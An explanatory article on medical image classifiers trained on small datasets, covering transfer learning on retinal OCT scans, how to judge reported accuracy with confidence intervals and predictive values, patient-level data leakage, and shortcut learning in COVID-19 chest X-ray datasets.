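# Security and reliability of medical image classifiers trained on small datasets

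## How a diagnostic classifier is built from few images

A medical image classifier is a program that takes an image, such as an X-ray or a scan of the eye, and returns a diagnosis or a probability for each of several diagnoses. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are layers of simple arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. To train one, a developer feeds it images whose diagnosis is known and compares its outputs with the correct diagnoses. The computer then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this process many thousands of times.

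Networks for everyday photographs learn this way from about a million labelled pictures. Medical datasets are seldom that large because each label takes a specialist's time, as *Leveraging CNN and Transfer Learning With EfficientNet for Enhanced Optical Coherence Tomography* explains for retinal scans. Many developers have only a small dataset, which here means a few hundred to several thousand labelled images. They usually turn to transfer learning, which adapts a network already trained on another task to the medical one. This pretrained network has most often learned to sort photographs from ImageNet, a public collection, into 1,000 categories.

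Daniel Kermany, Kang Zhang and colleagues published a widely used example in the journal *Cell* in 2018. They adapted Inception-v3, a network pretrained on ImageNet, to retinal scans and then to children's chest X-rays. The retinal classifier is the example for each step described below.

### Collecting, labelling and splitting the images

The retinal images are optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which show the layers of the retina in cross-section. They fall into four classes: choroidal neovascularization (abnormal blood vessels under the retina), diabetic macular edema (swelling from leaked fluid), drusen (deposits that are an early sign of macular degeneration) and normal. According to *Artificial Intelligence Versus Clinicians in Disease Diagnosis* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), five American and Chinese eye centres supplied 207,130 images, of which 108,312 passed a first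 quality review and were used for training.

*Recent Advanced Deep Learning Architectures for Retinal Fluid Segmentation* describes three tiers of labelling. Students removed scans with severe artifacts, four ophthalmologists independently graded the rest, and two retinal specialists with over 20 years' experience verified the labels. Few small datasets are labelled this carefully. Even so, *Deep Learning to Distinguish Edema Secondary to Retinal Vein Occlusion* found only 101,444 distinct images among the dataset's 108,312. The classes are also uneven, with 51,140 normal scans and 8,617 of drusen.

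Next the developer divides the images into three sets. The training set is used to adjust the weights, and the validation set is used to make decisions during development, such as when to stop training. The test set represents new patients, so it should stay untouched until the end. According to Shaw, in *AI, Transfer Learning, and Retinal Disease*, Kermany's team trained on scans from 4,686 patients and tested on 1,000 scans from 633 others, with 250 scans per class. Their validation scans came from the same patients as the training scans, so only the test result is of much use for judging how the classifier would perform on new patients. Having the same patients in both training and test sets can raise measured accuracy substantially. On one public version of these scans, *Inflation of test accuracy due to data leakage in deep learning-based classification* (2022) reports 77.0% accuracy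 after a split by image and 66.9% after a split that kept each patient's scans together.

### Adapting the pretrained network

Inception-v3 reduces each image to 2,048 numbers, called features, and its last layer turns those into scores for the 1,000 ImageNet categories. The developer replaces that layer with one that has four outputs, one for each retinal class. The new layer starts with random weights, so it has to be trained on the medical images. The developer can also choose whether to retrain the rest of the network.

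If the developer keeps all the other weights fixed, the network becomes a frozen feature extractor, and training changes only the last layer's 4 × 2,048 + 4 = 8,196 weights. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, about 22.9 million in Inception-v3. With 4,000 training images, the frozen network has about two trainable weights per image and the fine-tuned one has about 5,700. Even with all 108,312 scans, full fine-tuning leaves about 210 weights per image. A network with so many trainable weights per image can overfit, which means it memorises the training images and does worse on new ones.

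*Self-Supervised Learning Featuring Small-Scale Image Dataset for Treatable Retinal Diseases Classification* (Huang, Chiu and Mehta, 2024) uses an intermediate arrangement on Kermany's scans. It trains only the new layers for the first 20 epochs (passes through the training set), then also trains the last block of the pretrained network, at a much lower learning rate (in smaller steps). This order makes sense because new layers start with random weights and make large errors at first, which would otherwise disturb pretrained weights that were already good. The paper also rotates, flips and crops a fifth of the training images at random, a common way to extend a small dataset.

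Kermany's team stopped training after 100 epochs, when neither accuracy nor training error was improving any more. They also trained a "limited model" on 1,000 images per class, 4,000 in all. According to Huang and colleagues, it reached 93.4% accuracy, against 96.6% for the model trained on all the scans, a set 27 times larger. The limited model therefore misclassified 66 scans per thousand, compared with 34 for the full model.

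### Choosing a threshold and reporting accuracy

The trained network returns four probabilities for each scan, and the developer still has to decide which scans to flag for urgent referral. Kermany's team counted neovascularization and macular edema as urgent referrals. A simple rule would be to add the probabilities of those two conditions and flag the scan if the sum exceeds a threshold, such as 0.5. A lower threshold catches more disease but also sends more people to a specialist unnecessarily. The threshold is best chosen on the validation set, because choosing the one that performs best on the test images inflates the test result.

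Shen and colleagues report a sensitivity of 97.8% and a specificity of 97.4% for the full model. The test set held 500 urgent and 500 non-urgent scans, so the model correctly classified 489 of the urgent scans and 487 of the non-urgent ones.

| | Flagged as urgent | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent (neovascularization or macular edema) | 489 | 11 | 500 |
| Not urgent (drusen or normal) | 13 | 487 | 500 |

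Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the classifier flags, here 489 of 500. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that it clears, here 487 of 500, where "healthy" means "not urgent". Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right, which for this table is (489 + 487) / 1,000 = 97.6%. The reported accuracy is lower, 96.6%, probably because it refers to the four-way diagnosis, where the classifier chose the wrong disease but the right urgency for ten more scans.

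Accuracy also depends on the mix of cases. In a clinic where five patients in 100 need urgent referral, a program that flags nobody is 95% accurate.

The AUC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is calculated without choosing a threshold. Pairing every urgent scan with every non-urgent one gives 250,000 pairs here, and the AUC is the share of them in which the urgent scan has the higher score. An AUC of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. The AUC is useful for comparing networks, but a classifier with an excellent AUC can still miss many patients if its developer sets the threshold badly.

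Six experienced ophthalmologists read the same kind of scans for comparison. Their average accuracy was 95.9%, slightly below the network's. Their sensitivity was 99.3% and their specificity 95.4%, so they would miss three or four of 500 urgent scans, compared with the network's 11, but raise more false alarms. On a weighted error, which penalizes worse mistakes more heavily, the doctors did better, at 4.8% against 6.6%. Whether the network matched the experts depends on how much worse a missed case is than an unnecessary referral.

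For the children's chest X-rays, Shaw gives an accuracy of 92.8% in diagnosing pneumonia.

### What pretraining on photographs adds

Retinal photographs look nothing like the dogs and cars in ImageNet, and for some years developers used ImageNet networks on medical images without much evidence about what carried over. In *Transfusion*, Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) tested this by training the same networks twice, once from ImageNet weights and once from random ones. They used about 250,000 retinal photographs, split by patient, and 223,000 chest X-rays. They also designed a family of small networks with 1 to 8.5 million weights, compared with 23.6 million in ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet network.

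When the networks were trained on all the data, pretraining made little difference. ResNet-50 detected diabetic retinopathy with an AUC of 96.7% when it started from ImageNet weights and 96.4% when it started from random ones. The small networks also gained almost nothing from pretraining. Their AUCs were within about one percentage point of ResNet-50's, although they were far worse at classifying ImageNet photographs. On the chest X-rays, pretraining improved detection of some findings and slightly worsened it for others.

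The paper extends this conclusion to very small datasets, where it seems too strong. With the retinal training set cut to 5,000 images, ResNet-50 scored 92.2% from random weights and 94.6% from pretrained ones, while one of the small networks went from 93.6% to 93.9%. The paper attributes this difference to network size, arguing that pretraining mostly helps networks that are too large for the data. That may well be right, but the pretrained ResNet-50 still scored highest, and someone with 5,000 images would want to use it. ResNet-50's gain from pretraining shrank to 1.5 points at 10,000 images and 0.4 at 50,000.

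Raghu and colleagues then used a statistical method called canonical correlation analysis to measure how similar each layer's responses to the same images were before and after training. Large networks changed much less than small ones, especially in their lowest layers, which respond to edges and textures. This was true even when the large network started from random weights, so the quality of the photograph features cannot be the only explanation. ResNet-50's first-layer filters look much the same before and after fine-tuning, whereas fine-tuning partly erased a small network's initial filters.

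Another experiment tested how much of the benefit of pretraining comes from the learned features and how much from the scale of the weights. Each layer started with random weights that had the same mean and variance as its pretrained weights, which preserved their scale but none of the learned features. With 10,000 retinal photographs, this start gave an AUC of 94.4%, compared with 93.3% from ordinary random weights and 94.8% from the pretrained weights. Most of the benefit in that test therefore came from the scale of the weights.

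Huang and colleagues took a ResNet-50 pretrained on labelled ImageNet photographs and trained it on as few as 125 scans. With equal numbers of scans from each class, its accuracy on Kermany's test set averaged 80.3% after training on 125 scans, 93.3% after 500 and 98.0% after 4,000. At 125 scans, accuracy varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 11.6 points, so a single reported run at that size is weak evidence. The same architecture reached 90.9% with 125 scans when it was pretrained on the same photographs without their labels, using a method called MoCo-v2. Such self-supervised learning trains the network on a task that needs no human labels, for example recognising two altered copies of one picture as the same. When the 125 scans followed the natural, uneven mix of classes, accuracy fell to 64.2% with labelled pretraining and 81.6% with MoCo-v2.

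### How much of the network to retrain

In most direct comparisons, fine-tuning the whole pretrained network works better than using it as a frozen feature extractor, by a margin that depends on the number of labeled images. *DeepSeeNet* (2018), a classifier for macular degeneration, was more accurate when its developers fine-tuned all of Inception-v3 than when they trained only the last layers. Raghu and colleagues found the same with 5,000 retinal photographs, provided they stopped training early, and concluded that fine-tuning is always preferable.

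More recent results make "always" doubtful. *Dual-Kernel Adapter* (2026) compares full fine-tuning with last-layer training on photographs of skin lesions, using the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of alarms that are correct. With all the training data, full fine-tuning scored 0.483 and last-layer training 0.387. With 0.63% of the data, at most about 160 images, they scored 0.223 and 0.216, both poor results. A review, *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), describes a similar pattern in CT scans. With full data, fine-tuning had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) of 0.804, against 0.779 for the frozen network, but it lost more accuracy as the number of labels fell. The review also cites a study of UNI, a network pretrained on microscope slides of tissue, in which the fine-tuned and frozen versions did about equally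 well on local cases but the frozen version did better on cases from elsewhere.

A frozen extractor performs almost as well as fine-tuning when only a few hundred images are available, and it may generalize better to outside cases. Fine-tuning is usually justified with several thousand images. The claim about larger datasets is better supported, since the evidence here on outside cases comes from one cohort.

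### Starting points in 2025 and 2026

Developers still use ImageNet networks but now have many alternatives. Some are newer networks, such as the DINO series, trained on far more photographs without labels. *Does DINOv3 Set a New Medical Vision Standard?* (2025) notes promising medical results that often depend on careful tuning. Others are medical foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on medical images, often together with their written reports. *Foundation Models for Medical Imaging* (2026) gives the example of CheXzero, which learned from hundreds of thousands of chest X-rays and reports and can detect diseases that nobody had labelled for it.

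The benefit of medical pretraining is less settled than its popularity suggests. Isztl, Spitznagel and colleagues (2025), in *When Do Domain-Specific Foundation Models Justify Their Cost?*, fine-tuned all layers of about a dozen networks on each of four retinal tasks. On the smallest task, with 2,264 images of macular edema, SwinV2-tiny, an ImageNet network with 27.6 million weights, reached 99.24% accuracy. RETFound, which was pretrained on retinal images and is eleven times the size, reached 99.06%, and networks trained from scratch averaged 87.4%. RETFound came first only in grading diabetic retinopathy, the hardest task, with 71.15%. These are the best validation scores over 100 epochs, with no separate test set, so they are biased upward. The spacing of the scores also suggests that 99.24% and 99.06% differ by a single image. The advantage of pretraining over training from scratch is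 real, but these scores are weak evidence for ranking the pretrained networks.

*CRS-Bench* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reported more favourable results from 15 frozen networks, tested on skin, eye and chest images by training only a simple classifier on their features. On a set of 3,662 retinal photographs, MedGemma, a Google model pretrained on medical images and text, had an AUC of 0.958, against 0.880 for ResNet-50. The advantage of medical pretraining was largest when labels were scarcest. With 1% of the labels, fewer than 40 images, MedGemma still reached 0.884, slightly above ResNet-50 with all of them. But RETFound, a network specialised for retinal images, scored 0.907, below two of the networks pretrained on general photographs.

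The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because medical pretraining should matter more in Lin's setting, where the networks are frozen. A network pretrained on photographs can learn what it lacks during fine-tuning, but not while frozen. Still, the advantage of medical pretraining persisted when Lin and colleagues lightly fine-tuned the networks by adding small trainable modules (a technique called LoRA). The same three medically pretrained models stayed at the top of their overall reliability score, though much of the order below them changed.

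A frozen classifier also depends on the exact version of the network beneath it, and developers replace these networks often. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) compared the ten chest X-rays that different public models place nearest to a given X-ray. On average, two models had fewer than one of the ten in common. Developers therefore cannot simply reuse a last layer fitted to one model's features with another model. A linear conversion between the two models' features, fitted on 4,096 unlabelled X-rays, preserved 98.7% of the classifiers' AUC. Such a conversion could make upgrades easier, but the old classifier's test results do not cover the upgraded one.

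A finished classifier can fail without being attacked. It may have learned something other than the disease, which was a danger when researchers reused Kermany's X-rays of children in COVID-19 datasets, or it may be used on patients and scanners unlike those in its training set. An attacker can also make it fail by altering an image before it is classified or by adding doctored images to the training data, and can often download the same pretrained weights as the developer. An ordinary test set can reveal some failures that happen without an attack, but it contains no attacks, so a high score on it is no evidence that the classifier can resist them.

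## Checking what a reported accuracy is worth

A reported accuracy describes how well a classifier did on one set of test images. To judge how well it would do on new patients, a reader needs to know how many test cases there were, how many came from patients who were ill, and how the developer kept the test images separate from the training images. A good paper reports all of this, and the checks below don't require access to the classifier.

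### How much of the figure could be luck

Suppose a classifier correctly diagnoses 95 of 100 test patients. Another 100 patients from the same clinic could include more or fewer difficult cases, so the classifier might get 91 or 98 right. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. If the test were repeated many times and the range recalculated each time, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true accuracy.

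The Wilson interval suits any proportion, including accuracy, sensitivity and specificity. If p is the measured proportion, n the number of cases and z = 1.96 (the value for 95% confidence), its two limits are

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For 95 correct out of 100, the interval is centred on 0.933 and extends 0.045 either way, from about 89% to 98%.

Sensitivity depends only on the diseased cases, and a small test set may contain very few. If 20 of the 100 patients are ill and the classifier finds 19 of them, its sensitivity is 95%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 76% to 99%. The classifier might miss one ill patient in 100 or nearly one in four. The Wald interval, a simpler formula found in many textbooks, gives 85% to 105% for the same data, so its lower limit is too high and its upper limit is impossible.

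André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, tested how well different confidence intervals work in medical imaging. They took 19 trained models on each of 12 classification tasks, fitted a smooth distribution to each model's outputs and treated that distribution as the truth. They then drew thousands of samples from it and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true value. With only 10 test cases, the Wilson interval for accuracy contained it close to 95% of the time. Intervals from two versions of the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the test cases, did so 91% and 88% of the time. Above about 25 cases, the choice of interval made little difference.

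An interval can be reliable and still too wide to be useful. André and colleagues found that a classification study typically needs about 250 test cases to get an interval ten percentage points wide. The formula gives about the same number for a classifier with 80% accuracy, but only about 80 cases for one with 95% accuracy. For sensitivity, only diseased cases count toward these totals.

These intervals are calculated as if the test cases were independent, but several images of one patient are not. For the retinal classifier, which found 489 of 500 urgent scans, the Wilson interval for sensitivity is 96.1% to 98.8%. The uncertainty is probably somewhat larger because the 1,000 test scans came from 633 patients. The interval also leaves out variation between training runs, which Huang and colleagues found to be large with 125 training scans.

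### What a positive result means in the clinic

A patient who tests positive wants to know how likely they are to have the disease. This probability, called the positive predictive value, depends on how common the disease is among the people tested.

The share of a classifier's positive results that are right depends on how many of the patients are ill. Suppose its sensitivity and specificity are both 95%. If 5,000 of 10,000 patients are ill, it flags 4,750 of them along with 250 healthy people, so 95% of its positive results are right. If only 100 of the 10,000 are ill, it flags 95 of them along with 495 of the 9,900 healthy people, so only 95 of its 590 positive results are right, or about 16%. The share falls because there are far more healthy people to flag by mistake and far fewer ill people to flag correctly, even though the sensitivity and specificity are unchanged.

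The table shows the share of positive results that are correct at different disease rates. The retinal classifier's column uses its reported sensitivity of 97.8% and specificity of 97.4%.

| Share of patients who are ill | Sensitivity and specificity both 95% | Retinal classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 97% |
| 10% | 68% | 81% |
| 5% | 50% | 66% |
| 1% | 16% | 28% |

Many test sets, like the retinal one, contain equal numbers of ill and healthy cases and correspond to the top row. Most screening programmes are nearer the bottom row, where negative results are much more reliable than positive ones. When 1% of people are ill, the 95% classifier clears 9,410 people and is wrong about five of them.

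When disease is rare, a small error in the measured specificity matters a lot. If the 95% specificity came from 100 healthy test cases, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 89% to 98%. At a disease rate of 1%, the share of positive results that are correct could then be anywhere from 8% to 31%. These figures also hold only if sensitivity and specificity stay the same in the new setting. They may not, because people who come for screening often have milder disease than hospital patients.

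### Whether test patients were also in the training set

Confidence intervals and prevalence calculations are only useful if the test was fair. Data leakage, in which information from the test set reaches the training process, makes the test unfair, and no formula can correct the result afterwards. Leakage most often happens when a developer has several images of each patient and splits the images at random, so that most patients have images in both the training and test sets.

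Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*, measured how accuracy changes when slices from the same person can be in both the training and test sets. They used MRI scans of people with Alzheimer's or Parkinson's disease and equal numbers of healthy people, and took the eight slices with the most visual information from each scan. They then adapted three pretrained networks twice, once with all of a person's slices kept in the same set and once with the slices free to be in either. The table shows accuracy on the test slices, averaged over the three networks, where guessing would score 50%.

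| Dataset | People | Split by person | Split by slice |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASIS (Alzheimer's) | 200 | 67.0% | 96.7% |
| ADNI (Alzheimer's) | 200 | 68.4% | 95.8% |
| Small samples of OASIS | 34 | 55.4% | 99.2% |
| PPMI (early Parkinson's) | 200 | 47.7% | 94.8% |
| Versilia (early Parkinson's) | 34 | 49.4% | 95.5% |
| OASIS with random labels | 200 | 51.1% | 94.8% |

In the last row, the researchers assigned "ill" or "healthy" to each person at random, so the networks had no disease to learn. They still scored about 95% when the data was split by slice, because they could recognise the person in a test slice and give the label they had learned for that person. The networks also learned nothing useful about Parkinson's disease, yet splitting by slice made them appear highly accurate.

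Leakage also reversed the effect of dataset size. With a proper split, cutting the Alzheimer's data from 200 people to 34 lowered accuracy from 67% to 55%, as expected, but with the leaky split, the same cut raised accuracy. Yagis and colleagues acknowledge that their networks overfitted heavily and that better-tuned ones might have shown a smaller gap between the two splits.

The gap can be much smaller. Li and Oluwadare (2026), in *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification*, trained four networks to distinguish three types of brain tumour, using 3,064 slices from 233 patients. Splitting by image instead of by patient raised balanced accuracy by only 3 to 5 points, for example from 93.9% to 98.2% for ResNet-50. But the networks already scored above 92% with a split by patient, so they had little room to improve, and leakage cut each network's error rate by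 more than half. Leakage also made the networks' confidence look more trustworthy. For ResNet-50, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 3.2 points to 0.3.

Leakage inflated accuracy on the retinal scans described earlier by about ten points. No standard correction exists for a leaky result, so the only remedy is to repeat the test with a proper split.

Developers should nearly always split images by patient, whatever the images show. *Eye-Specific Supervision and Fellow-Eye Leakage Audit for Multi-Disease Binocular Fundus Recognition* (2026) notes that a random split can put a patient's left eye in the training set and the right eye in the test set. *Patient-Level, Leakage-Aware Deep Learning for Cross-Center Periapical Radiograph Classification* (2026) groups dental X-rays by patient because many patients contribute more than one tooth. With microscope slides, which developers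 cut into thousands of small tiles, leakage between the training and test sets can inflate results by as much as 41 points, according to earlier work cited in *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026).

### Copies in public datasets

A developer can also inherit leakage by using a public dataset's official split. Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026), in *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, audited three public collections of brain-tumour scans. In the most widely used one, 460 of the 1,600 official test images had a near-copy in the official training set. Of the 201 test images the team could trace to a patient, 192 had another slice from the same patient in the training set. A second collection is not an independent test for a model trained on the first, because 83% of its images are also in the first.

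Vangala and colleagues first looked for copies with a perceptual hash, a common tool that gives similar pictures similar codes. It flagged 93% of the test images in Kermany's set of children's chest X-rays, because chest X-rays resemble one another too closely for such a coarse tool. They then shrank every image to 64 × 64 pixels and flagged pairs whose pixel values had a correlation of at least 0.98. This stricter method found no copies in Kermany's set.

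Deleting the 460 copies from the test set raised balanced accuracy by only 0.9 points, averaged over nine networks. Such a small change after removing duplicates is only weak evidence that the dataset is sound, because many of the remaining test images probably still show patients from the training set. File properties alone, such as size and format, also separated tumour from no tumour with 95.9% balanced accuracy, which suggests that the networks had shortcuts available.

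### Other ways for the test set to leak

Leakage can happen even when a developer intends to split by patient, if some processing comes before the split. Augmentation, which adds rotated or flipped copies of images, is a frequent cause. If images are augmented before the split, the training set can contain a rotated copy of a test image.

Maleki, Ovens and colleagues (2022) measured this in *Generalizability of Machine Learning Models*, using 22,000 patches cut from 110 microscope slides of lung cancer. Augmenting the patches before the split raised the F1 score by 46.0%, and putting patches from the same patient in different sets raised it by 21.8%. These figures come from single training runs, so their exact size is uncertain. In a separate experiment, repeated 100 times, they predicted whether head and neck cancers would return. Duplicating cases of the rarer outcome is a common way to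 balance the classes, but doing so before the split raised the F1 score by 71.2% compared with the correctly trained model, which performed poorly.

Choosing a model by its test score is harder to detect, because the paper may describe a sound split. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a classifier, each with a true accuracy of 90%, and tests them all on the same 100 images. If their errors were independent, the best version would score about 95% on average, by luck alone. Real versions share many of their errors, so the gain is usually smaller, but it always favours the developer. Varoquaux and Cheplygina (2022), in *Machine learning for medical imaging*, use "overfitting by observer" for a related habit, in which a researcher keeps adjusting the method until the measured accuracy improves. The separate validation set is meant to prevent this by letting developers compare versions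 without using the test images.

The number of published results that suffer from leakage is hard to estimate because many papers do not describe their split well enough. Yagis and colleagues list nine earlier MRI studies with clear leakage, which reported accuracies between 90.5% and 99.9%. One of them used the same 200 people from OASIS and reported 96.25%, whereas similar networks reached 66% with a split by person. A review by Wen and colleagues, cited in *Eye-Specific Supervision and Fellow-Eye Leakage Audit for Multi-Disease Binocular Fundus Recognition*, found possible leakage in more than half of the Alzheimer's papers it surveyed. The problem persists. *From Single-Modal to Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence in Alzheimer’s Disease*, a systematic review from 2026, found that about 31% of studies used slices or patches, and that few of those with neural networks reported splitting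 by person.

Sometimes only a replication raises the suspicion of data leakage. *Using a ResNet-18 Network to Detect Features of Alzheimer’s Disease* describes an attempt to reproduce accuracies of up to 99.99% on functional MRI. The results came close to the published ones only when the replicators split the data by slice, and even then their median accuracy was 84%. This is a good reason not to rely on the original study's figures, though it does not prove that the study had leakage.

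### Claims to beat earlier methods

Papers often present a classifier as better than its predecessors, usually by a small margin. In *Confidence intervals uncovered*, Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2024) examined all 221 papers on segmentation (outlining organs or lesions in an image) from MICCAI 2023, a leading conference on medical imaging. Only one reported a confidence interval, and more than half gave no measure of variability. The researchers could estimate the missing interval for 77 papers from the published average and the test set size. Its median width was 0.03 on a quality scale from 0 to 1, three times the median gap between the best method and the runner-up.

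*False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up study, added 126 classification papers from the same conference. More than 80% of the papers claimed to beat earlier methods, but only 13% of those on classification backed the claim with a statistical test. For the 43 classification papers with enough detail, the researchers calculated the probability that the second-ranked method was at least as good as the top-ranked one. It exceeded 5% in 86% of these papers and 30% in 58%. This probability can't exceed 50%, because the top-ranked method had the higher score, so a value of 30% means the evidence that it was better is weak.

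The median test set had 500 images and the median gap was one percentage point, or five images. A gap of five images is stronger evidence that one classifier is better when the two make more of the same mistakes. Suppose one gets 25 of 500 wrong and the other 30. If they share none of these errors, they disagree on 55 images, and the probability that the second is really at least as good as the first is about 25%. If they share 20 errors, they disagree on 15 images and the probability falls to about 11%.

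Papers rarely report this overlap, so the 2025 study assumed typical values from 12 other tasks. For two very accurate classifiers, such as the pair above, those values are impossibly low, and the study's rule then assumes that the two share no errors. This is the most pessimistic case, so the 86% may be somewhat too high. The conclusion probably still holds, because a one-point gain on 500 images is weak evidence under most realistic assumptions. The study estimates that demonstrating such a gain takes a test set at least eight times larger, or about 4,000 images, which few developers with a small dataset could assemble.

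Contests give similar results without any assumption about overlap. Varoquaux and Cheplygina studied eight medical-imaging contests on Kaggle, which scores entries on one test set during the contest and on a hidden one at the end. In five, an entry's score typically changed between the two sets by more than the gap between the winner and the entry at the top-10% mark. A buyer choosing between two classifiers whose reported accuracies differ by one point would do better to compare them on the buyer's own patients.

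### Why small studies can report higher accuracy

Published studies with more data often report lower accuracy, even though more training data should make a classifier better. Varoquaux and Cheplygina combined 478 studies of computer diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease from six earlier reviews. Studies with more participants tended to report lower accuracy, especially in predicting whose mild symptoms will get worse, which is the most useful question.

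Selective publication is part of the explanation. Suppose many teams test classifiers whose true accuracy is 80%. With 40 test patients each, the luckiest tenth of teams will measure about 88% or more. With 1,000 test patients, the luckiest tenth will measure only about 82%. If journals and authors prefer high figures, published small studies will report higher accuracy than published large ones. Leakage can widen the difference, as it did in the samples of 34 people. Large studies also tend to include a wider range of patients and scanners, which makes the task harder and closer to real practice.

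Later studies did better than earlier ones of similar size, so the field has progressed despite this pattern. But a very high accuracy from a few dozen patients should make a reader more suspicious. Varoquaux and Cheplygina recommend at least several hundred test cases, and ideally thousands.

### What the reporting guidelines ask for

Two checklists cover most of the information these checks require. CLAIM, the Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging, dates from 2020 and has 42 items, according to *Tasks for artificial intelligence in prostate MRI*. Under CLAIM, a paper should describe where the images came from, who labelled them, how the model was trained and how the data were divided. The training, validation and test sets should be separate, and the paper should state whether they are separated by image, patient or institution. TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, covers clinical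 prediction models of all kinds, and papers that follow it should report performance figures with confidence intervals.

Compliance with reporting guidelines is patchy. *Systematic review of research design and reporting of imaging studies* found that half the studies of neural networks for cancer diagnosis documented two or fewer sets of data, so their "test" results may have been validation or training results. *AI in radiological imaging of soft-tissue and bone tumours* audited 325 studies and found an average score of 19.8 out of 38 on the methods items of the CLAIM checklist. A 2026 review of dental implant imaging, *Artificial Intelligence for Radiographic Diagnosis of Peri-Implantitis*, found a better average of 73% across the checklist, but few of its studies estimated uncertainty, and none had tested its model on patients from another institution.

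A study can score high on a checklist because it is well described, even if it was poorly done. For example, a paper that states that its images were split at random satisfies the item on data division, but its accuracy is still inflated. Maleki and colleagues similarly complain that the guidelines offer little advice on sound method.

Someone deciding whether to use a classifier can ask the developer for more than the paper contains. The most useful request is a list of all the images, with a coded patient number and the set each image belonged to, plus the correct diagnosis and the classifier's output for each test image. With that list, they can look for patients in more than one set and recalculate the sensitivity, the specificity and their confidence intervals in an afternoon.

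## Checking whether the classifier recognises disease or something else

Splitting images by patient stops a classifier from scoring well by recognising people it has already seen. The classifier can still learn a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the label in the dataset but is not a sign of the disease. Test images usually come from the same dataset and contain the same shortcut, so measured accuracy stays high, but accuracy falls in a clinic where the feature no longer predicts the disease. The shortcuts described here arose by accident, but an attacker can also plant one as a backdoor.

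### How a classifier learns a shortcut

During training, a network reduces its error using any feature that separates the classes, whether or not a doctor would use it. Suppose a developer takes every diseased image from one hospital and every healthy image from another. The two hospitals' scanners may produce different contrast, and their technicians may put the letter that marks the patient's left or right side in different corners. Either difference then predicts the diagnosis perfectly. Signs of disease are often faint and vary between patients, so the network can reduce its error faster by learning the differences between hospitals.

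A weaker link between source and disease can also mislead. Suppose two hospitals each supply 1,000 chest X-rays, and 300 from the first and 20 from the second show pneumonia. A program that recognises only the hospital, and gives every X-ray from the first a higher score, has an AUC of 0.76. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues found that networks can identify the hospital an X-ray came from, and that differences in the text on the images can substitute for signs of pneumonia.

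Shortcuts also occur within a single hospital, because doctors leave traces of their decisions in the images. Dermatologists often mark a suspicious mole with surgical ink before photographing it, so a classifier that relies on the ink partly repeats the suspicion of the doctor it is supposed to advise. Winkler and colleagues (2019) found that such ink made a network more likely to classify a harmless mole as melanoma.

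A classifier can learn to recognise the treatment for a disease instead of the disease itself. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, which is visible on later X-rays. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports that classifiers for collapsed lung performed worse on two large public collections when the researchers excluded images with drains. A classifier that relies on drains will do well on patients already treated but badly on the untreated patients it is meant to find.

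### How developers assembled the COVID-19 datasets

The COVID-19 classifiers of 2020 are the best-documented case of shortcut learning in medical imaging. Few X-rays of COVID-19 patients were public when the pandemic began, and most developers used one small collection on GitHub, which Cohen and colleagues had gathered from scientific papers and websites. For comparison, they took X-rays of healthy people and patients with other kinds of pneumonia from older collections. As a result, in many datasets all the COVID-19 images came from one source and all the others came from elsewhere.

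*A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images* (Maguolo and Nanni, 2020) describes an early study by Narin and colleagues. The study combined 50 COVID-19 X-rays from the GitHub collection with 50 healthy ones from a copy of Kermany's children's X-rays, and a fine-tuned ResNet-50 reached 98% accuracy. Children's chests differ from adults' in size and proportions, so a network could score this well by distinguishing children from adults. The 95% confidence interval for 98 correct out of 100 is 93% to 99%, but it does not show whether the network detected disease or age.

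In *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020) reviewed 61 studies in detail and found that 16 used Kermany's X-rays as the comparison group. These studies commonly failed to mention that the patients were aged one to five. Many also credited the images to the person who had uploaded a copy to Kaggle, which made their origin harder to trace.

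### Diagnosing COVID-19 without the lungs

Maguolo and Nanni tested whether a network could recognise an X-ray's source when most of the lungs were hidden. They used the 144 frontal X-rays then in the GitHub collection and three comparison collections: the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) collection, CheXpert, and Kermany's collection of children's X-rays. They resized each image so that its shorter side was 360 pixels and blacked out a large square in the middle. They then fine-tuned AlexNet, an older pretrained network, to identify which collection each image came from.

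If the collections differ only in the diseases they contain, the AUC should be close to 0.5 when most of the lungs are hidden. The table gives the AUC for distinguishing COVID-19 images from each of the others.

| Hidden area | COVID-19 vs NIH | COVID-19 vs CheXpert | COVID-19 vs children |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300-pixel square | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.993 |
| 270-pixel square | 0.921 | 0.965 | 0.990 |
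| 240-pixel square, after cropping and contrast adjustment | 0.921 | 0.957 | 0.974 |

The contrast adjustment and cropping were meant to remove obvious differences between the collections, but they hardly helped. The edges of the lungs sometimes remained visible, so a little of the network's success could reflect real disease. Disease can't be the main explanation, because the network also distinguished the three comparison collections from one another with AUCs of at least 0.99.

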